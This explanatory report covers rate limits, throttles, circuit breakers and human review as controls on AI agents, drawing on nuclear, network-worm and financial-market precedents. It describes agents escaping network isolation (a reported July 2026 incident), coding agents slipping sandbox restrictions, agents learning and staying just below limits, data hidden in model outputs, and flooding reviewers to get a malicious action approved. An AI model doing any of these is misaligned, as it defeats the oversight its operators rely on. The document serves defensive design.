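Criterion 28 of the US design criteria for nuclear power plants, reproduced in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, requires limits on "the potential amount and rate of reactivity increase". Reactivity measures how strongly a reactor's chain reaction tends to grow. The limits must ensure that an accident neither damages the boundary that contains the coolant nor seriously impairs cooling of the core. These limits on amount and rate resemble budgets and rate limits in software.

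Operators raise a reactor's power by pulling out control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) explains that the rods must move quickly enough to keep up with the fastest change expected in normal operation, but that their speed is also limited to make accidents less severe. In an emergency shutdown, the rods must go in fast enough to protect the reactor. Similarly, a company should be able to revoke an agent's permissions much faster than the agent can gain them.

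The physics of a reactor's core provides some protection without relying on control rods or operators. Criterion 11 of the regulation *10 CFR 50 App A* requires the core's natural response to tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. AI agents have no natural equivalent, because gaining one credential usually makes the next easier to get.

Reactor designers can also calculate how fast reactivity would rise if a rod came out. In a review document, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for curves showing the maximum rates. The reactor rule supports limiting both amount and rate, but it doesn't help an operator choose the numbers for agents, because there is no comparable figure for how fast a new model could gain resources.

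### Strengths and failures of each kind

Physical limits are generally harder to remove remotely than software controls. An attacker who steals every password in a company still can't increase the capacity of its cables. But hardware designed to be secure can have flaws too. Ansari notes researchers repeatedly found ways to attack Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says more research is needed on protecting the components that chip-level controls would rely on.

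A physical limit usually can't distinguish harmful actions from useful ones. A connection limited to 10 megabits a second can still send a 100-byte command to delete a database in 80 microseconds. The design by Ma and colleagues is more selective than most because it slows AI models much more than most other programs on the same chip, but it can't distinguish a model planning a theft from one answering a customer. A software check can inspect a command and block it, but it may also block legitimate commands or miss a harmful one in a form its programmers didn't expect.

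Software limits are much easier to adjust than physical ones. An engineer can raise a gateway's limit in seconds, whereas replacing network equipment may take days. That delay is also a safeguard, because neither an agent nor an engineer in a hurry can raise a physical limit on impulse. Cutting a connection completely doesn't involve the same delay, since someone in the building can unplug a cable as quickly as an engineer can change a setting.

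The money, time and disruption involved vary more within each kind of control than between the two kinds. A slow network link is cheap to buy, but it may restrict every customer. The design by Ma and colleagues would add a negligible number of small storage circuits to a chip, fewer than about 10,000, but it would still need a new chip. Ansari cites an estimate that another proposed control, which measures computing on the chip, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then another 4 years to become widespread. A gateway check could be in use the same day, although someone has to update it as tools change.

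One mistake in a software limit can remove it entirely. If software limits a 10-gigabit-per-second connection to 10 megabits per second and an attacker turns the software off, copying 2 terabytes takes 27 minutes instead of 18.5 days. By contrast, a bandwidth limit built into equipment is more likely to become inadequate gradually, as attackers learn to compress weights or staff add connections that nobody counts.

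Some hardware controls fail by stopping legitimate work. Ansari describes a proposed licensing scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If a hospital's licence expired because of a clerical error, an hour of computing would take more than four days.

### Why designers combine them

Physical limits and software controls fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. Suppose a developer sets a software limit of 5 megabits a second and sends all the traffic through equipment that can't carry more than 10. Engineers can adjust the software limit as demand changes, and an alarm can sound when traffic approaches it. If an attacker turns off the software limit, the speed can only double, so copying 2 terabytes takes 18.5 days instead of 37.

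The physical and software limits must not share a weakness. If one administrator's password controls both the software and the network equipment's firmware, an attacker who steals it can remove both limits.

Software can also make a physical limit more effective. An attacker could hide stolen data in a model's ordinary answers, where a bandwidth limit can't distinguish it from legitimate text. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate server to check whether the model would have produced each answer. In tests on one 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, making theft at least 200 times slower.

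Combined with a limit of 10 megabits a second, that would extend the time needed from 18.5 days to about ten years, or to between 37 days and about eight months if the attacker compressed the weights first. But the result depends on the checking server staying secure, and it covers only data hidden in the model's answers. An attacker who found a connection that the server didn't check would face only the bandwidth limit.

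Neither kind of limit applies to someone else's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their network isolation and reached Hugging Face's systems, where OpenAI's limits on processors and bandwidth no longer applied. An agent can also get trusted software to act for it. Ziv Karliner, co-founder of Pillar Security, reports in a 2026 column for SC Media that the company's researchers studied seven cases in which coding agents escaped their restrictions because trusted programs outside those restrictions could act on the agents' output.

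Once an agent can use another company's computers, its operators depend on that company's limits and response time. The agent may need only a few hundred bytes to log in to those computers and give them instructions, so a bandwidth limit offers almost no protection against this. The operators have to block the connection, either by checking where the agent is trying to connect or by giving it no outside connection.

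## What throttling did in computer networks and financial markets

In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed slowing the spread of computer worms by limiting outgoing connections from machines they had already infected. Antivirus software mostly relied on signatures, which are fragments of a known worm's code. Skilled people had to write a signature for each new worm while it continued to spread. Williamson's program, the virus throttle, needed no signature because it reacted only to how quickly a machine contacted others that were new to it.

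### How the virus throttle works

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that ran on Linux. It keeps a list, called the working set, of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted. All connections to machines on the list go through immediately. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a delay queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, together with any others to the same machine. That machine then replaces the oldest one on the list.

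Most people would rarely notice the throttle, because an ordinary computer often contacts no more than one new machine a second and mostly returns to the same few. A worm looking for victims may try hundreds of new addresses a second, so its requests pile up in the queue. A long queue is therefore a sign of a possible worm, and the throttle blocks all new connections when the queue reaches 100. A legitimate program that sends a short burst of requests only has to wait a little.

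The time this takes depends on the worm's speed. If a worm tries a new machines a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by a − 1 each second and fills in

100/(a − 1) seconds.

A worm that tries 20 new machines a second would fill the queue in about 5.3 seconds, and Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds with a harmless test worm. At 2 new machines a second, it would take 100 seconds. A worm that tries one new machine a second or fewer never fills the queue.

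The throttle stopped the real Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after letting out a single connection. A version for another type of network traffic stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. These times are shorter than the formula predicts, probably because the worms sent their connections in bursts.

Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines, varying how many had throttles and running each setup ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines changed that time only slightly. With throttles on three-quarters of them, Nimda reached about half the machines in 20 minutes and still hadn't reached all of them after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm couldn't spread at all.

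Partial coverage did so little because the throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it. Four unprotected machines were enough to infect several protected ones. Partial coverage had more effect on the worm's traffic, which fell by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had the throttle and by about 90% when three-quarters did.

The evidence on ordinary use was more limited. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own computers reported no problems. When Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulated throttle, most of it passed without delay and none of it set off the alarm. They called both results preliminary.

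### False alarms and slow worms

*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) compares the throttle with a method the paper proposes, using traffic recorded at an internet provider in 2003 and 2004. The proposed method relies on worms usually getting no answer when they guess addresses. Each machine starts with ten credits, loses one when it contacts a new machine, and gains two if the connection succeeds. If a share θ of its connections succeed, a machine gains 2θ − 1 credits per attempt on average, so it can continue indefinitely if more than half succeed. A second test counts the failures to determine whether the machine is infected.

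The recordings covered 855 active machines, 12 of which had worms.

| Result | Virus throttle | Schechter and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Worms caught | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| False alarms | 0 | 6 |
| Alarms about file-sharing programs | 5 | 17 |
| Machines slowed unnecessarily | 143 | 0 |
| New contacts before catching a fast worm | 6 or 7 | 10 |
| New contacts before catching a slow scanner | 102 and 526 | 10 and 10 |

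The throttle raised no false alarms but needlessly slowed about one machine in six, even though Schechter and colleagues counted a machine as slowed only if its queue held more than five requests. Web pages were one likely cause, since many load images from ten or more servers. A mail server may contact new machines so often that the throttle cuts it off.

The throttle's more serious weakness was against slow scanners. A program that made 526 new contacts under a limit of about one a second must have run for almost nine minutes before the throttle caught it. The throttle was quickest to catch the most noticeable worms. Schechter and colleagues tested only a dozen worms, and the throttle was a rival to their own method, so the exact scores matter less than this pattern, which also follows from the formula.

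Measuring over longer periods can help. In *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, Sekar, Xie and colleagues wanted to catch worms that contact as few as one new machine every ten seconds. Catching them in a 20-second window means raising an alarm at more than two new contacts, a level ordinary computers routinely exceed. In a 500-second window the threshold is 50, which few ordinary computers reach because their bursts of new contacts don't last. Sekar and colleagues therefore used several windows at once, short ones for fast worms and long ones for slow worms.

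Sekar and colleagues tried this on traffic from 1,133 computers in a university department. On one test day, a single 20-second window raised an average of 3.37 alarms every ten seconds, or about 1,200 an hour. The combined windows raised 0.04, or about 14 an hour. That is still more than 300 alarms a day, and the researchers couldn't check which were false. Over 65% of the alarms came from fewer than 2% of the computers, which would make them quicker to investigate.

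Sekar and colleagues also simulated the delay between an alarm and a person's response, assuming that an administrator takes between 60 and 500 seconds to isolate an infected machine. With a worm that tried one address every two seconds, isolation alone left about 60% of vulnerable machines infected after 1,000 seconds. Adding a rate limit based on a single window cut this to about 30%, and using several windows cut it to 10%. This is fairly direct evidence that a limit can give people useful time to respond, although the simulated administrator always responded within about eight minutes.

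Later tests showed that such results depend heavily on the network. In *Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, Stafford and Li ran six detectors on traffic from four networks. With its published settings, the detector by Sekar and colleagues raised alarms in every minute of the recording from one university department and raised none on the recording from another campus. Online games and file sharing confused several of the detectors. An operator who copied a threshold from another company could therefore get constant alarms or none.

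Stafford and Li also gave some worms a list of machines that would answer. The detector by Schechter and colleagues had been the most reliable against worms that guessed addresses, but it never caught a worm with an unlimited list, because hardly any of that worm's connections failed. A worm that used such a list and made one contact a minute could escape all six detectors. The detectors only raised alarms, but a throttle that relies on the same signals would miss the same worms.

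Another way to tell worms from ordinary programs is to check whether a machine looked up a domain name before connecting. People and programs usually start from a name such as example.com, while a worm guessing addresses has no name to look up. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several kinds of limit on real traffic and found that those based on name lookups made substantially fewer errors. That signal would be much less useful against an AI agent, which can look up names as easily as a browser.

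### Making agents pay to enter

A virus throttle runs on or near the machine it limits, so a website that receives too many requests from other people's agents can't install one there. The website could limit each account instead, but that fails if an agent can open a thousand accounts. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) proposes making each agent solve puzzles before it gets in. The website needs little computation to produce and check the puzzles, but a language model has to generate a lot of text to solve them, which costs its operator money.

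Existing puzzles didn't meet Kumar and colleagues' requirements. AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs, the picture tests that websites use to keep bots out. Attackers with graphics processors or networks of hijacked computers can easily do proof-of-work calculations, and an agent can look up the answers to trivia questions. Kumar and colleagues start from a randomly chosen word and subject and generate a text rebus, a puzzle whose clues combine to give a hidden word. Solving it takes several steps and some general knowledge. The website prepares the puzzles in advance and can make them harder or easier.

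Solving the puzzles used in a session cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. If a website spent one cent on each session, a company scraping it 100,000 times would pay up to $9,200, and the website would pay $1,000. A single visit would cost the agent up to about nine cents, which is unlikely to discourage anyone. The puzzles therefore restrain the total number of visits more than they delay each one. They don't limit simultaneous visits, since a hundred sub-agents can each solve a puzzle at the same time.

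The puzzles are a serious burden on people. On a test website, human participants took 11 minutes and only partly solved the puzzles, while a web agent solved all of them in two to five minutes. An agent connecting to a tool server through MCP got in within 17 seconds. A website that showed these puzzles to everyone would lock out its human visitors before it stopped the agents, so it would need another way to recognise people. Easier puzzles would help legitimate agents that run on small models, but they would also make scraping easier.

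### Limits that market regulators require

For decades, trading firms have used programs that act faster than their staff, and regulators require several kinds of limit on these programs. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, requires brokers that have direct access to an exchange, or give it to their customers, to check orders before the exchange receives them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, are outside set price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates.

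The European Union's Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. It also requires a "repeated automated execution throttle", which switches a trading system off after it has applied a strategy a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee switches it back on. An ordinary rate limit would only slow a faulty program down. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second.

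Trading halts apply to everyone at once. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Individual shares also have their own price bands. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for at least five minutes.

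### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a limit at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, did little to contain a fault because nobody had connected the limit to the trading system. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders triggered it.

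The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. When the market opened, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders, because it no longer counted the shares it traded.

While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

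Knight had limits and warnings that could have reduced the loss. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order. The screen staff used to monitor the firm's positions didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error on the router. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them as they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to prevent the whole loss.

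The engineers then made things worse. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on those servers as well. A limit on orders per second would have reduced the damage in those 45 minutes, but it wouldn't have helped the engineers find the faulty server. An automatic block at $2 million would have protected the firm even while the engineers were wrong about the cause.

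### Whether halts calm a market

A very short trading halt sometimes works well. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, prices steadied when trading resumed and began to recover soon after. The pause was too short for most people to decide anything, but it gave buyers' programs time to return.

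The same report describes a speed limit that failed. A fund was selling 75,000 of these futures through a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders began rapidly passing contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, so its limit loosened just as the market was becoming less stable. An AI agent's quota could loosen in the same way if it grows with overall traffic.

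Halts can also encourage the rush they are meant to prevent. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limits how far a share price can move in a day. It found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of this near the lower one.

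China's experience in January 2016 looks like a stronger case. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening from the first halt, and closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after only four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the halts may not have caused the fall. But with the thresholds only two percentage points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so before the second closed the market for the day.

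Four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020 went better. Prices did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual shares with similar price movements that hadn't led to a halt. On the first full day of trading after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison cases and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Part of the difference may arise because exchanges halt the shares that are already the most uncertain, but the study doesn't support the idea that a pause is calming in itself. The evidence as a whole is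 mixed and suggests that the spacing of the thresholds and traders' expectations matter a great deal.

### Circuit breakers for an economy of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes adapting these halts to markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. It addresses the risk that many limited agents could together become as capable as a single very advanced system. Its circuit breakers would react to warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

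The market would respond in tiers. It would first raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast-moving agents, or on one part of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity. Every halt would trigger an analysis of the problem, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This rule would be stricter than the one for most stock market halts, which end after a set time.

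Related controls would monitor for sudden growth in agents' abilities. If one agent created others too quickly, or if success rates on test tasks jumped, the market could quarantine the agents involved and restrict their resources. In an emergency, it could switch off risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the details of monitoring secret so that agents can't plan around it. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, though an agent could still learn a threshold by triggering it.

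The paper proposes all of this but gives no numerical thresholds and tests none of the circuit breakers. It also assumes that the market connects to the open internet only through monitored channels and that every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents are economically useful only if they can affect the outside world, and that every channel allowing this is also a possible way out.

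### How far the comparison carries

Nobody had programmed the worms in these tests to avoid a throttle. Nimda, for example, would have spread further if it had contacted only one new machine a second. An AI agent can learn the limit from documentation or from which requests fail, then stay just below it. It can also find working addresses in a company's files instead of guessing them, much like the worms that escaped detection in Stafford and Li's tests. The throttle's record of detecting worms is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect agents that try to avoid it. It is more relevant to an agent stuck in a loop, which has no reason to hide.

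A throttle restricts even an agent that deliberately stays below the limit, but only to the number the operator chose. A limit of one new machine a second suits ordinary office traffic, but it allows 86,400 new machines a day. An operator worried about such an agent might allow only ten a day. The working set is another weakness, because it allows unlimited connections to familiar machines. An agent copying a customer database might need to contact only one machine, which it already used every day.

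In financial markets, some traders try to get around the limits, but their orders have to pass through a small number of exchanges that can refuse them all. Regulators also know which firms are trading and can fine them afterwards, as the SEC did when it fined Knight $12 million. An AI agent, by contrast, may use a cloud provider, a bank and an email service in the same minute, and none of them can see or stop what it does at the other two.

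A company can recreate part of this arrangement with a gateway that can pause all its agents at once and, like the EU's trading rules, requires a named employee to restart them. Like any gateway limit, the pause wouldn't stop actions that an agent takes without going through the gateway.

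## Whether people can use the time a limit gives them

A pause helps only if an employee finds out what went wrong before restarting the agents. A two-hour hold on a payment protects nobody if the reviewer is asleep, has ninety other requests waiting, or can't tell from the request what the payment is for. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way systems of many agents can fail.

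### How many requests one person can review

Suppose the support agent needs approval for every refund and sends 60 requests an hour, and a careful review takes 3 minutes. One person can then review at most 20 requests an hour, so the company needs three people who do nothing else.

The agent's rate limit follows from that number. If a share f of its actions needs approval, and R reviewers take m minutes over each request, the agent can take at most

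60R/(fm) actions an hour.

If every action needs approval and one reviewer spends three minutes on each, the limit is 20 actions an hour. If only one action in ten needs approval, the limit rises to 200. Twenty sub-agents sharing that reviewer can each make one approval request an hour. If the reviewer also has to look up the customer's history, so that each review takes 12 minutes, the limit when every action needs approval falls from 20 to 5.

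Even 20 requests an hour is too many in practice, because a reviewer who is busy every minute can never catch up after a rush. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from request to decision is 1/(20 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests an hour. The average is 6 minutes at 10 requests an hour, 15 minutes at 16 and an hour at 19.

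A limit also has to account for reviewers' working hours. A reviewer who works eight hours a day can make at most 160 decisions, so an agent that runs day and night has to average fewer than 7 requests an hour for the reviewer to keep up. If the agent made 20 an hour, the reviewer would find 320 requests each morning, or two days' work. Urgent requests also need someone on call at night. OpenAI changed its rules for paging staff after the July 2026 incident.

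### A model of a reviewer who tires

This calculation assumes that the hundredth review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead models a reviewer whose reviews get worse.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the others run automatically. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

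r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five. At 20 requests an hour, the decline would begin after 75 minutes and reach the bottom after three and a quarter hours.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
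|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when the reviewer checks only some of the agent's actions. Dangerous actions run automatically if too few are sent for review, but sending too many uses up the reviewer's attention on routine actions and leaves too little for the dangerous ones.

None of this evidence comes from human subjects. Turan alone labelled the actions and chose the fatigue curve, and acknowledges that the peak follows directly from that curve. The risk scores came from a real model, but the reviewer was simulated. To measure how far reviewers agree about risk, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different characters. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one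 called 45.

The result also depends on the reviewer getting all 125 actions without a rest. If the company slowed the agent so that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw 25 requests a day and recovered overnight, that reviewer would miss nothing under the same formula. The model is an argument against overloading reviewers, which an operator can avoid by slowing the agent as well as by approving more actions automatically.

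Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100. A cap on requests per shift would help similarly, as long as the gateway holds further requests until a rested reviewer is available.

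### What approval records show

Claude Code users approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Many users also let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The rise may reflect growing trust. But Claude Code asks about every action by default, so according to the study, some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

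Records like these can't show how well people review. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does a careless one who refuses 30 at random and probably stops at most one bad request.

The records also leave out actions that never led to a request. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

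Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reading, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Those rejections suggest that people pay attention when a decision seems to matter. However, users may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so they could object to plans far more often than to safe commands even if they read both with equal care.

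### An experiment with a planted command

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which request was bad. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

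Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and can block it, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This is evidence from real people that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, but the early figure is more worrying because it is below the 20% that Turan's reviewer still catches when completely exhausted. If other reviewers behave like these testers, slowing the agent might prevent the fall from 17% to 5%, but they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

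Some reviewers would probably do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. An engineer guarding a company's only customer database has more reason to read carefully before approving. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It had earlier reported that the checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

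Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the two groups may have had different users and tasks, and a model graded the sessions.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and its user, who also has a job to do, starts to approve requests out of habit. Because the agent is usually right, the user gets less practice at the work and loses track of what the agent is doing. The user is then poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. Lisanne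 Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents would then learn to produce more such summaries, and users would examine the agents' work even less.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for poor checking is fairly direct. One study it cites found that experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct, because much of it comes from studies of older kinds of automation or of chatbots, including one that measured brain activity in people writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues infer from related findings that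 the training loop is possible, but they don't report a case of it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference is a good reason to doubt that people will adapt quickly, but only long-term studies of reviewers could show whether they eventually do.

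If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a company can't measure its reviewers once and rely on the result for years. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. An hour of this practice each day would reduce the maximum one reviewer can handle from 160 requests to 140, so the agent's limit would have to fall too.

### Testing reviewers

A company can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic's vendor did, by mixing fake bad requests in with the real ones, making sure that approving a fake one has no effect, and counting how many of the fakes the reviewers refuse. The fake requests should resemble mistakes the agent could plausibly make, and some should come late in the shift.

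A few planted errors are not enough to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If the company plants four a day, it has 20 after a working week. If the reviewer catches 12 of them, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. By the 3/n rule, the reviewer would have to catch 60 in a row to support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, and planting that many would take three weeks.

The company can also measure how long a reviewer spends on a request (dwell time) and the share of requests the reviewer refuses (the override rate). Both are easy to collect but harder to interpret.

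| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The share falls late in the shift | The later errors were harder to spot |
| Dwell time | Reviewers decide in 8 seconds when a proper check takes 3 minutes | The requests are simple and familiar |
| Override rate | It falls towards zero | The agent has improved |

If the override rate falls but reviewers still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved, whereas if they miss them, they have probably stopped reading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the agent's measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrides an agent known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that companies run drills to time how long it takes to stop the system.

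A company can then use the results to set the agent's speed. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors at 10 requests an hour and 60% at 20, a company that needs to catch 90% should limit the agent to 10 requests an hour for each reviewer, even though a reviewer can click through 20.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Staff might then manipulate the measures, by leaving requests open without reading them to increase their dwell time, or by refusing a few harmless requests to increase their number of overrides.

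### What EU law requires

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. These overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that frameworks of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. A company still has to work out how many requests an hour its reviewers can handle.

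Many agents will fall outside the duty because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that only refunds customers would probably not qualify, but one that helps choose who gets a training place might.

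The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Slowing the agent or approving actions in advance

If reviewers can handle only 20 requests an hour, the company can limit the agent to 20 an hour. A person then sees every action before it takes effect, including kinds of action that nobody thought of when writing the rules. Human review can protect against irreversible harm only if it happens before the action. The drawback is that most of the agent's speed goes unused.

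*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the alternative of approving some reversible actions in advance and letting them run at machine speed. A person can still halt them at any time and checks a sample afterwards. The paper assesses each kind of action by how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the company could undo the action, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. It treats reversibility as the most important criterion. An agent might block a suspicious internet address on its own if the block expires automatically, but it would need informed approval to change the code that controls logins. Only people could expand the set of actions approved in advance.

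The company might approve in advance any store credit of up to $50 that the support agent issues, because it can cancel the credit within two days. It would still require approval for bank transfers. This resembles the last stage of a staged grant, except that the actions approved in advance must also be reversible.

This treatment may suit most of what agents do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that acts once a second would take about 29 irreversible actions an hour. One reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each can check only 20, so the agent would have to take no more than 2,500 actions an hour in total for the reviewer to keep up.

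An action that is easy to undo once may be hard to undo hundreds of times. If the agent issued 395 mistaken credits before anyone stopped it, and each took 3 minutes to cancel, one person would need almost 20 hours to cancel them all. So even actions approved in advance need a rate limit based on how quickly staff can reverse them.

Checking a sample also catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the agent issues 400 credits a day and an auditor checks 20. If a fault affects one in ten credits, the auditor has an 88% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and can then look for the rest. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 18%. For a single mistake it is 5%, no better than Anthropic's testers managed at the end of a long session.

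Supporters of either approach can agree that asking people to approve hundreds of routine actions a day is poor protection. They can also agree that actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse should wait for a person who has time to understand them, and that someone must always be able to stop the agent. Anthropic, which favours automatic checks for most work, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. The two sides disagree mainly about actions that could do moderate harm but that the company can undo.

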